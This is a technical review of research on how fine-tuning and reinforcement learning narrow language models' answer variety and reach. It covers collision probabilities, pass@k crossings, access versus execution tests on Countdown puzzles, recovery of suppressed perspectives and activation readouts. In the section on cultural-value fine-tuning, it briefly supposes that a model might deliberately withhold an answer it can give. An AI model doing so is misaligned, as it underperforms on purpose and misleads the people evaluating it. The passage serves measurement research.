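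Using a temperature of 0.6 for every model keeps decoding constant, but it affects some models more than others. If one token determines the approach, a temperature of 0.6 raises the odds between two approaches to the power of 1/0.6. Odds of 4 to 1 become about 10 to 1, and odds of 10 to 1 become about 46 to 1. A moderate preference introduced by training can therefore look like near-certainty. The researchers also tested the base model at its recommended settings (temperature 1.0, top-p 0.7) and found that the matched settings lowered its distance by about 11 percent, which is small compared with a 62 percent loss. They didn't vary the trained models' temperature, so it's unknown how much of the measured loss would remain at a temperature of 1.

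Overlap between training and test data is a smaller worry. A model may repeat a solution it has memorised, and between 7 and 30 percent of the text in six of the benchmarks also appeared in the post-training data. But the other nine tasks had little or no overlap and showed the same general pattern.

### When fine-tuning restores breadth

Skobelev and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result in September 2026. They found that SFT can increase or decrease the variety of a model's answers, and that with enough data it brings that variety close to that of the human answers the model learns from.

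They measure the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, which they call the collision probability:

C = Σᵢ p(i)².

The collision probability is the chance that two answers are the same. R is the model's collision probability divided by the human one. At 1 the model is as varied as people, at 2 it has half as many effective choices, and below 1 it is too varied. If people used the four methods for the quadratic problem in the same proportions as the base model (0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10), their collision probability would be 0.30. After the reward step, the model completes the square with probability 0.852 and has a collision probability of 0.74, so R would be about 2.5.

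In one experiment, researchers trained four instruction-tuned models with up to four billion parameters on answers to three large opinion surveys, two American and one international. Each prompt described a person's age, sex, education and other characteristics, and asked the model to choose an answer by letter. Before this training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, depending on the survey, while the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to 1. After more than about 3,000 examples, the medians for all four models on all three surveys were within 10 percent of 1. Training on fewer examples could increase the loss of options. On the General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B went from 0.99 to 2.22 early in training, losing more than half of its effective choices, before it returned to 0.99.

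Suppose the population's proportions are again 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and small samples lead half of all training runs to learn 0.50, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10 and the other half to learn 0.30, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The learned proportions are right on average, but the runs' average collision probability is 0.32, compared with 0.30 for the population. Random errors of this kind always raise the average collision probability, while a systematic error can raise or lower it. For example, a model that still gives each of the four approaches a probability of 0.25 has a collision probability of 0.25, so it is more varied than the population.

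More data reduces both kinds of error if the model can learn the population's answers. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human answers to the model's. A divergence of 0.01 therefore limits the gap to 0.1. But the divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer, so at an average of 0.01 per token, a 100-token answer has a total divergence of 1. The limit on the gap is then also 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The guarantee is therefore useful for one-letter survey answers but not for essays.

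The researchers also tested longer answers, using Python solutions to programming problems and treating programs with similar syntax trees as partial matches. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved the median ratios of the two models that were too varied from 0.74 and 0.84 to 0.92 and 1.00, and that of the most repetitive model from 1.64 to 0.97. These results are less reliable than the survey results because the models ran with different default decoding settings and the analysis included only programs that parsed as valid Python. For one model, just 13.5 percent did before fine-tuning.

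A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give different answers from people. If 70 percent of people favour a policy but only 30 percent of the model's answers do, the collision probabilities are equal. In the surveys, Skobelev and colleagues also checked the proportions themselves, which moved much closer to the human ones in every case.

The two studies are compatible because Karouzos and colleagues compare the trained model with its base model, while Skobelev and colleagues compare it with the source of its training data. If two teachers give less varied answers than the base model, a student that imitates them successfully will move closer to its data and further from the base model's breadth. The instruction line's SFT stage also fits this account, since breadth rose when a narrowed model learned from more sources.

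To test this explanation, a researcher could draw 16 answers per prompt from the teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, in the proportions used for the SFT data, and compute the same embedding distance. If the teachers' answers are as close together as the student's, the data account for the loss. If they are more varied, SFT narrowed the student beyond its data. A researcher could also train the Olmo 3 base model on many human answers to each prompt and check whether it keeps their variety.

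Neither test would settle what happens in DPO and reinforcement learning, whose target policy may be narrower than the human answers. Skobelev and colleagues point out that more preference data can bring a model closer to that policy but can't remove a difference between the policy and the human answers.

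## How to test whether training has put solutions out of reach

A model's answers can become less varied even if it can still solve every problem it could solve before. Researchers test whether training has put solutions out of reach by giving a model many attempts at each problem and checking whether any succeeds. This test is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Some researchers think that RLVR only makes a model more reliable on problems its base model could already solve, and that the model loses some solutions in the process. Others think a model can also learn to solve new problems through RLVR.

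### Pass@k and crossing curves

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A benchmark's score is the average over its problems. Since p is unknown, researchers have to estimate pass@k from a sample. Putting the observed share of correct answers into the formula gives a value that is too low on average. The usual method is to sample n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

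1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the sample are all wrong. If one answer in 20 is correct, half of all possible sets of ten include it, so the estimate of pass@10 is 0.50. Putting 1/20 into the first formula would give 0.40. The second method is unbiased, meaning that it gives the true pass@k on average, because k answers picked at random from n independent ones are themselves k independent attempts.

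The estimate can still be noisy, especially when n equals k, because each problem then scores 1 if any answer is correct and 0 if none is. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average would score 1 in about 64 percent of tests with 1,024 attempts, so repeating the test could easily give a different result.

Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves each in 5 percent of attempts. The trained model solves the first in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the second.

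| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 45.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 50.0% |
| 13 | 48.7% | 50.0% |
| 14 | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50.0% |

The trained model is nine times as accurate on the first attempt, but it can't score above 50 percent because it can't solve the second problem. The base model overtakes it at k = 14.

### Base models with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found crossings like this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they mainly tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared each with a version that other researchers had trained by GRPO with no prior SFT. The six benchmarks ranged from the school problems of GSM8K to the 30 American competition problems of AIME 2024.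 They sampled from all the models at a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95, with no worked examples in the prompt.

The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. In one block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model failed four that its starting model could solve and solved one that its starting model could not.

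Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They measured the perplexity of each solution under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p over a text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token, so it is low when the text is predictable to the model. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the more predictable of the base model's own solutions. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already available in the base model.

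The perplexity test is weak support for this, partly because it covers only two problems. A solution may also depend on one unusual step that barely affects its perplexity. If the base model gave a single token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million, that token would raise the perplexity by only about 1.4 percent. The lists of solved problems are better evidence because they show directly which problems each model solved within its budget of attempts.

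### Lucky answers and sound reasoning

A model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64 percent chance of including the right answer to a given problem.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without showing any working. The base model then had a sound solution for five of six hard problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model had one for four of six. Some of the base model's rare successes are clearly sound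 solutions, but the AIME check is too small to show how many.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose CoT-Pass@K, a stricter score that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They used a smaller reasoning model as the judge and checked its reliability by hand. DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained by RLVR, scored higher than the original model at every k up to 1,024.

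In the two-problem example, suppose only a fifth of the base model's correct answers have sound reasoning, while all of the trained model's do. The base model then finds a sound solution in 1 percent of attempts and overtakes the trained model at k = 69 instead of k = 14. Stricter scoring delays the crossing, but prevents it only if there are enough problems that the base model never solves soundly. If the trained model's lead lasts to k = 1,024, it therefore seriously challenges Yue and colleagues' account, at least for this pair of models.

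The comparison depends on the judge. If the judge wrongly accepts faulty solutions, the base model probably benefits more, because it produces more of them. But a judge that rejects sound solutions because they are untidy or skip steps could make the base model look worse than it is. Lucky answers are also a less convincing explanation for the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

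Wen and colleagues support their result with a theorem about GRPO. Let s be the probability that an attempt's reasoning is sound, α the probability that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the probability that unsound reasoning does. The average reward is sα + (1 − s)β. On average, sound attempts score (1 − s)(α − β) above this, and unsound attempts score s(α − β) below it. As long as α is greater than β and the groups of attempts are large, training makes sound reasoning more likely overall, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

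The theorem doesn't show that training reaches new solutions, because if s is zero, there are no sound attempts to reward. It also doesn't establish how probability is divided among sound solutions. Their total probability can rise while a rare one becomes rarer, as happened to the second correct option in the earlier GRPO calculation.

### Longer training

The length of training seems to matter. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested three checkpoints on 821 similar problems and on MATH500, an easier set. The table gives scores in percent.

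| Checkpoint | Similar problems, k = 1 | Similar problems, k = 256 | MATH500, k = 1 | MATH500, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the model had made most of its gain at k = 1 and lost almost nothing at k = 256. The next 300 steps raised the score on the similar problems by about 3 points at k = 1 and lowered it by more than 4 at k = 256. In a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, pass@256 on the similar problems was between 67.0 and 69.7, and all six slightly beat the base model on MATH500. These results don't fit the claim that base models always do better at large k.

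ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, argues for training longer. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, cite it as evidence that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve. Wen and colleagues, apparently describing the same paper, report that Liu's team found new reasoning patterns but also some loss in pass@k. Liu's team suspected that earlier runs had covered a single subject, such as mathematics, and had stopped before real exploration began. Longer training made matters worse in Yue and colleagues' experiment, so extra steps alone can't be enough. Any gain would have to depend on the range of tasks or the controls on training.

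Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain the loss by how training divides its effort. A small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

At k = 256, pass@k rises with p at a rate of 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. Once a model solves a problem in one of every eight attempts, further improvement on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256. Training still rewards that improvement, and the resulting updates concentrate the model's probability further.

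Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with eight attempts per problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. In another run, they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 on the same benchmarks rose above the base model's.

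Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so Chen and colleagues gave every wrong attempt a reward of −1. This made the model's usual mistakes less likely and left more probability for other answers, including correct ones.

However, eight failures don't mean that a problem was out of reach. A model with a 99 percent chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts will still fail eight times in a row about 87 percent of the time. The experiment shows that training on problems the model failed eight times can improve reach, but the model could probably already solve many of them.

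For more direct evidence, the researchers tracked 976 test problems through the ordinary 20-epoch run. The base model had failed all 256 attempts at 265 of them. A problem counts as gained if only the final model solved it and lost if only the base model did.

| Correct answers required from the model that solved it | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 256 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 of 256 | 17 | 91 |
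| At least 5 of 256 | 3 | 32 |

The stricter rows matter because a single success can easily be luck. If a problem's difficulty for the model hasn't changed, a single success across both tests is equally likely to fall in either one. With five successes, the chance that all of them fall in the later test is about 3 percent. Ordinary training therefore put solutions out of reach at this budget. The evidence that it also brought new ones within reach is weaker, since only three gained problems pass the stricter test.

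More problems had been gained at epoch 2 (70) than at the end. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar order in a much larger model, a trillion-parameter base model trained directly with reinforcement learning. It reports a "discovery" phase, when the range of solvable problems grows, followed by a long "sharpening" phase, when the model becomes more reliable within that range.

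This could reconcile the two sides, since studies that test a model at different points in training would reach different conclusions. But Tang and colleagues describe discovery as unlocking "dormant pathways", which is also compatible with the view that the base model already had the solutions at very low probability. They also raised the limit on response length from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens during the first stage of training, so some of the newly solved problems may only have needed longer responses.

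### Starting from a different model

The effect of RLVR may also depend on the training that came before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and saved checkpoints. From each checkpoint, they trained one version by reinforcement learning alone and another by SFT followed by reinforcement learning, then tested both on GSM8K.

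Direct reinforcement learning improved both pass@1 and pass@32. On a checkpoint trained on only 4 billion tokens of text, pass@1 rose from about 2 to 18 percent. When SFT came first, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues infer that the narrowing comes from SFT. In their account, the model has already been trained on solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning mostly refines those instead of finding others.

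Their results may also have a simpler explanation, which is that SFT had already raised pass@32 substantially, so reinforcement learning had less room to improve it. For checkpoints with at least 10 billion tokens of pretraining, direct reinforcement learning and the standard sequence ended at about the same pass@32, although the two routes look very different when each stage is compared with the one before it.

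SFT also can't be the whole cause of the losses in other studies. Yue and colleagues' mathematics models had skipped it too, and their base models still overtook them, though often only beyond k = 32, where Bansal and colleagues stopped measuring. Bansal and colleagues' experiment shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always lower pass@k, at least for small models and up to k = 32. On harder competition problems, direct reinforcement learning worked less well unless the pretraining data included more mathematics.

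### Adding a teacher's solutions

Yue and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from solutions written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model at every k they tested, with a clear improvement at large k. This shows that pass@k can detect when training brings more solutions within reach.

Cai and colleagues combine a small amount of this teaching with reinforcement learning. They first have the model attempt each training problem 256 times to find the ones it solves rarely or never. A teacher model then writes solutions to 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, ten that it solved only after many attempts and ten that it narrowly failed to solve. The researchers fine-tune the model on these solutions, then train it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeat the whole process three times.

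Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had left unsolved. They left 350 problems unsolved in total, which included the remaining 312 and another 38 that the starting models had solved but that training put out of reach within 256 attempts.

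These gains are much larger than those in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but reinforcement learning may not have caused them. The main comparison doesn't include a model that learned from the teacher's solutions without GRPO. Some of the starting scores are also surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to judge another model's reasoning, solved only 15.2 percent of MATH500 on the first attempt. It may have run out of space or presented its answers in a form that the checker didn't recognise. If so, part of the improvement could come from learning to finish and format an answer. Chen and colleagues found that accepting a correct answer in any marked box in the response raised the base model's scores on every benchmark.

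### What a result at large k means

A claim that a solution is out of reach depends on the number of attempts allowed. Softmax gives every permitted answer some probability, so with unlimited attempts any model would eventually solve every problem. If a model fails a problem 1,024 times, its success rate is, with 95 percent confidence, below about 0.3 percent. The true rate could be 0.1 percent or one in a billion, and the solution would be far harder to recover at the lower rate. Researchers should report the whole curve of problems solved against the number of attempts, k, because the choice of k can change which model looks better. In the two-problem example, one model appears to have the wider reach at k = 10 and the other at k = 20.

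The sampling settings can also determine whether a solution appears. As with the Olmo 3 models, a temperature of 0.6 may exaggerate the effect of training. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's (0.9 on one benchmark). The trained model improved slightly but was still behind the base model at large k, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss. Top-p sampling can remove a necessary step altogether, in which case no number of attempts will find the solution.

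An average such as pass@k can also stay the same while the set of solvable problems changes, for example if the model learns to solve 40 problems and loses the ability to solve 40 others. Counting gains and losses separately, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids this, but each count must be compared with what chance alone would produce. Neither pass@k nor these counts can detect a lost approach if another approach still solves the problem.

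One success in 1,000 attempts also doesn't mean that a model considers the solution in any ordinary sense. A solution with a probability of 0.001 belongs to the model's option set only if the threshold is set extremely low. Someone who generates 1,000 answers still needs to recognise the correct one, which is easy for a program that has to pass tests but often impossible for advice or an essay. Large-k results are therefore most relevant to further training and automated search, which can use a rare success once a checker has found it.

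### Where the dispute stands

The evidence up to July 2026 supports a narrower claim than Yue and colleagues made. Ordinary RLVR on mathematics makes models much more reliable, but with common training recipes, long runs tend to put more problems out of reach than they bring within reach. Short runs show little of this effect. Wen and colleagues' results also suggest that scoring only the final answer exaggerates what base models can do, though this is a less convincing explanation for the losses in programming.

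Whether RLVR can teach a model something new is less settled. After training, a few problems go from no successes in 256 attempts to several, but the base model might have solved them in 10,000. Sampling the base model that many times on only those problems would show how many it could already solve, but only rarely. The largest gains came from adding a teacher's solutions, and nobody disputes that this can teach a model to solve new problems. Apart from *Ring-Zero*, the experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most of the problems were mathematical. Yue and colleagues suggest that the limit may not hold for agents that act over many turns, because the environment can give them information they would never have produced on their own.

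## How to tell a lost ability from an option the model no longer starts

If a model fails to produce a solution in a thousand attempts, it may be unable to carry out the solution, or it may never start it. A model that can't carry it out probably needs more training, while one that never starts may only need a different first line. Counting finished answers can't distinguish these cases, because the solution is missing in both.

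### Access and execution

The probability of solving a problem by a particular approach, b, is the product of two factors:

P(solve by b) = P(start b) × P(finish correctly, having started b).

The first factor is called access and the second execution. In the four-approach problem, the reward step cut the probability of the symmetry argument to 0.004. If the model still finishes the argument whenever it starts it, access has fallen to 0.004 and execution is 1. But the probability would also be 0.004 if access were 0.10 and execution 0.04, with the model starting the argument as often as before and nearly always getting it wrong.

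A researcher can test which has happened by writing the first step for the model and letting it continue. The model would finish almost every time if it could still carry out the approach but rarely started it, and about 4 times in 100 if it had lost the ability. The supplied step must commit the model to the approach without giving away the rest. "Both x = 0 and x = 6 give 11" contains most of the symmetry argument, so finishing from there would show very little. The test also measures something slightly different from execution in the formula, because the model has to continue from a start it didn't choose.

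### Supplying the first step in a number puzzle

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, applied this test to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number once. A program can list every solution, so the researchers know which options exist even if the model never produces them. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, two solutions are 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. Zhou and Li group solutions by their first number and operator, so both belong to the "4 ×" family. Other solutions start with 5 −, 7 × or 9 −.

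They trained Qwen2.5-3B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that, unlike GRPO, rates each attempt against a learned estimate of the expected reward. They then sampled 320 attempts at each of 150 new puzzles. Coverage in the table is the average share of a puzzle's valid solutions that appeared at least once among the 320 attempts.

| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@64 | Coverage |
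|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.097 |
| Step 50 | 0.051 | 0.500 | 0.337 |
| Step 150 | 0.323 | 0.441 | 0.152 |
| Step 275 | 0.285 | 0.376 | 0.111 |

The comparison starts at step 50 because the base model gave fewer than 3 percent of its answers in the required format. From there to step 275, pass@1 rose to between five and six times its value at step 50, and coverage fell by two-thirds. In the paper's text, the rise is "more than fiftyfold", which would fit a start at step 25, when pass@1 was 0.005. Coverage at the end was still slightly above the base model's, so the model lost breadth it had gained earlier in the same training run. Harder puzzles becoming unsolvable can't explain the whole fall, because coverage also fell on the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both steps, from 0.564 to 0.286, while pass@1 on them rose from 0.117 to 0.737.

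Zhou and Li then picked up to two families per puzzle and had the model continue from an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *". They used their solver to write these openings because ones cut from the model's own successful attempts would have carried hints about the rest of the solution. When those attempts were cut just after the first operator, the model finished 99.9 percent of them. The next table shows how often the model reached a valid solution in the chosen family. The GRPO rows come from a public series of checkpoints trained from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

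| Checkpoint | No opening | Opening supplied |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, step 50 | 0.009 | 0.113 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.018 | 0.212 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.056 | 0.131 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.104 | 0.188 |

In both runs, the later checkpoint finished more often from a supplied opening, so execution improved. On exactly matched puzzles, families and prompts, the PPO model's rate rose by 10.7 percentage points. Choosing at random among the possible continuations would succeed about 7 percent of the time, so the final rate of 21 percent isn't luck, though it's far from reliable.

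The jump from 0.018 to 0.212 is weaker evidence about access than it looks. At step 50, before most of the narrowing, supplying the opening already multiplied the rate by about twelve. Zhou and Li's prompt for this test also seems to have hurt the PPO model. Without a supplied opening, the model succeeded in only 6 percent of attempts by any route, compared with 28.5 percent in ordinary sampling. Some of the jump may therefore come from the opening helping the model past an unfamiliar prompt. In the GRPO test, which used the model's usual prompt, supplying the opening less than doubled the rate.

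Better evidence that training reduced access comes from 28 families that the PPO model started at least 5 percent of the time at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When given the opening, the model finished 47.5 percent of the time at step 50 and 52.9 percent at step 275, a difference well within the margin of error. The model no longer started these solutions but could still finish them about as well as before.

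These families were favourable cases because the model had used them regularly at step 50. On a separate set of puzzles, Zhou and Li supplied openings for 276 families that the model never started, whether or not it had used them earlier. The model succeeded from these openings only 8.7 percent of the time. Four-number puzzles were also much harder. The success rate on them was 4.9 percent at step 275, compared with 1.3 percent for random continuation. The paper's title fits the options the model once used better than it fits all valid options.

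The test also changes how some large-k failures can be interpreted. At step 275, the PPO model failed all 2,048 attempts at each of 33 puzzles it had solved at step 50. It never gave a readable answer to any of them within its 256-token limit. Zhou and Li took failed attempts at 32 of these puzzles, cut them at the point where the model would try again, and let it continue. It then succeeded 11.7 percent of the time with no added arithmetic and 22.7 percent with a workable opening. The model could therefore still solve some puzzles for which its pass@k was zero, and missing openings were only part of the reason it had failed.

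The PPO model lost variety mainly because it started fewer options, but it became more accurate mainly because it got better at completing the ones it started. Zhou and Li attribute 65.5 percent of the change in its success rate to execution and 34.5 percent to access.

### A second run and larger models

The GRPO run narrowed in a similar way. Zhou and Li removed 15 puzzles that might have been in the training data and tested the model on the other 135. Between steps 25 and 450, pass@1 rose from 0.121 to 0.429, coverage of solutions fell from 0.467 to 0.268, and coverage of opening families fell from 0.932 to 0.571.

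In ordinary mathematics, no program can list every solution, so Zhou and Li used the first complete calculation in an attempt as a stand-in for how the attempt opened. On six benchmarks, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The average entropy of the first calculation fell from 1.063 to 0.744 at 7 billion parameters and from 1.207 to 0.711 at 14 billion, while pass@64 hardly changed. Wrong answers don't explain the drop, because entropy also fell among correct GSM8K answers alone. In the 7-billion-parameter pair, it went from 0.894 to 0.285, which is equivalent to going from about 2.4 effective first calculations to 1.3.

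One GSM8K problem is to find how many cookies Henry baked last year, given how many he has left after dropping some. The 7-billion-parameter base model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct attempts. The trained model did so in none of its 64 correct attempts, 53 of which used the same kind of equation.

The researchers also gave the trained model first calculations that the base model had used but the trained model hadn't in 64 attempts. The trained model then reached a correct solution 85 percent of the time on GSM8K and 71 percent on MATH500. This is weaker evidence than the Countdown result, because a first calculation restricts the rest of the solution much less here. Someone who has written 110 + 5 = 115 for Henry's cookies can still go back to the equation. Execution may also matter more in long solutions. On another set of four-number puzzles, the later checkpoint's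 advantage over the earlier one shrank as more of the solution remained to be written.

Zhou and Li clearly separated access from execution, but only for one kind of puzzle and in two training runs of three-billion-parameter models. Their PPO run used no KL penalty and only one attempt per puzzle at each step, and both choices may have encouraged narrowing.

### Scoring options the model doesn't write

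A researcher with access to token probabilities can feed the model a complete solution it never wrote and check the probability of each token. This takes one pass through the model, whereas sampling would probably take millions of attempts to find a solution with a one-in-a-million probability. The researcher can also see at which step the solution became unlikely.

At steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run, Zhou and Li measured the log-probability of each token in 1,530 correct continuations from their solver. Between those steps, the average fell by 4.50 for tokens before the first operator, which makes a token about 90 times less likely. For tokens after the operator, it fell by 0.28, or a factor of about 1.3. In the GRPO run, the falls were 8.08 and 0.71.

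The contrast between the opening and the rest is smaller over whole passages because the opening is short. In the PPO run, the total log-probability fell by 8.50 for the opening and 3.06 for the rest, so the rest also became about 21 times less likely, even though the model had become better at finishing solutions when given the opening. Both can happen because each score covers one exact text, and the model may reach the answer in other words or through another solution in the same family. One text's score is only a lower limit on the option's probability.

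The opening's score may also have fallen partly because the wording at the start of the line was unfamiliar. Zhou and Li say that the largest fall was at the number that selects the family, immediately before the operator. But their position-by-position figures show the largest fall, 7.5, three tokens before the operator, and a fall of only 0.9 at the token directly before it.

### Mixing in weights from an earlier checkpoint

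If the later model still has the ability, restoring some of its earlier behavior might bring back variety without reducing accuracy. Zhou and Li averaged the PPO model's parameters from steps 50 and 275 in layers 20 to 28 and kept the step 275 parameters in the other layers. They chose the settings on 50 puzzles and tested them on the other 100, with 64 attempts per puzzle. Coverage rose 37 percent, from 0.111 to 0.152. Pass@1 rose from 0.278 to 0.305, a difference that could be due to chance.

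Asking the model for a different valid method raised coverage by only 0.014. Drawing half the attempts from each checkpoint raised coverage to 0.211, but pass@1 dropped to 0.161. The weight-mixing result is consistent with an access problem but doesn't prove one, because averaging parameters can change both how a model starts an answer and how it continues.

A more direct check was to divide the attempts evenly among workable openings. With the same token budget as ordinary sampling, this raised coverage by 0.077 at step 275 and made no difference at step 50. This is what we would expect if, between those steps, coverage had become limited by which openings the model tried. The method needs a solver to identify workable openings, so it is more useful for diagnosis than as a general remedy.

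### Asking for the missing option

For opinions and advice, there may be no natural first step to supply, but a researcher can still ask for the missing option. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used such requests to test whether a model had lost the ability to take another perspective or had only narrowed its default answers. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, covering six dimensions of cultural values. Each question offers two reasonable actions, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open.

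They trained a separate copy of the model towards each end of each dimension, which makes twelve runs, and tested the copies on questions left out of training. A neutral prompt measured the default. A second prompt described one of the two values and told the model to answer by it, and a third asked only which answer matched the described value. A question counted as followed or recognised only if the model succeeded for both values. These are the averages for Llama-3.1:

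| Measure | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows a request for either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answer for either side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

After fine-tuning, the model chose the trained side on nearly every question, even when prompted to do the opposite. Dierking and colleagues call this a "can't" failure if the model also fails to recognise the requested answer, and a "won't" failure if it recognises the answer but doesn't give it. Most were "can't" failures. A model might also deliberately withhold an option, and a failed request alone wouldn't distinguish that from a lost ability.

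Recognition is an imperfect test of ability. Before training, the model followed requests on 88 percent of questions and recognised the answers on 76 percent, so on at least 12 percent it followed the request but failed the recognition test. In a smaller experiment with political survey questions, recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent during fine-tuning, while the ability to follow requests fell from 46 to 31 percent.

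The last column of the table suggests that the ability was easy to recover. Dierking and colleagues trained the narrowed models only to recognise which answer matched which value. After a few updates, the models responded to requests again, though their default mostly stayed the same. But the recognition and request prompts had similar wording, so this training may have partly taught the models to follow requests directly.

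Free writing gives the clearest sign that much of the ability had survived. The researchers removed the answer options and asked the same fine-tuned models to respond in their own words. Another model rated the responses from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 fully expresses the requested side. When the models were asked to take the side they had been trained against, their average rating fell only from 6.28 to 5.12. They could still argue for an answer they almost never chose from a list, so testing them only with multiple-choice questions would have greatly overestimated the loss.

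Training can also narrow the default without greatly reducing this ability. In DPO runs on GPT-4.1 mini, nearly all default answers moved to the trained side at every setting. The model still followed requests on more than 80 percent of questions with a KL penalty weight of 2, but on fewer than 25 percent with a weight of 0.05.

The multiple-choice scores compare the probabilities of the letters A and B, and three of the twelve fine-tuned Llama models put almost no probability on either letter. This doesn't explain the main result, because the six models that kept at least 80 percent of their probability on the letters also followed requests at most 0.9 percent of the time. However, each setting had only one training run, and the training was deliberately one-sided. The results show what such training can do, but they don't measure how much commercial assistants have lost.

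### Reading unwritten options from activations

Internal readouts might show whether a model represents an option that it doesn't write. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe one called the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation tends to make a model say, now or later. For each layer, the researchers measure how small changes in the activations affect the model's final layer and average the effects over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix, J. For an activation h, the lens then calculates

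softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where norm rescales the result and W is the model's own table for turning its final activations into token scores. The output is a ranked list of words.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it. The lens ranked "Soccer" high just before the model answered "Soccer". Replacing the soccer component of the activations with the rugby one changed the answer to "Rugby", so the representation affected the choice. Across 14 categories, the lens's ranking of ten possible answers closely followed the model's output probabilities, so at that point in a response the lens adds little to reading those probabilities directly.

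The lens adds more when the content isn't about to appear in the output. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, it wrote only the sentence, but "orange" topped the lens's list partway through the word "crookedly". When the model silently counted the characters in a 40-character line, "forty" appeared in the readout along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". These could be competing answers, or the model may just represent nearby numbers in similar ways. Only an intervention like the soccer swap could show whether one of them was an alternative answer the model was considering.

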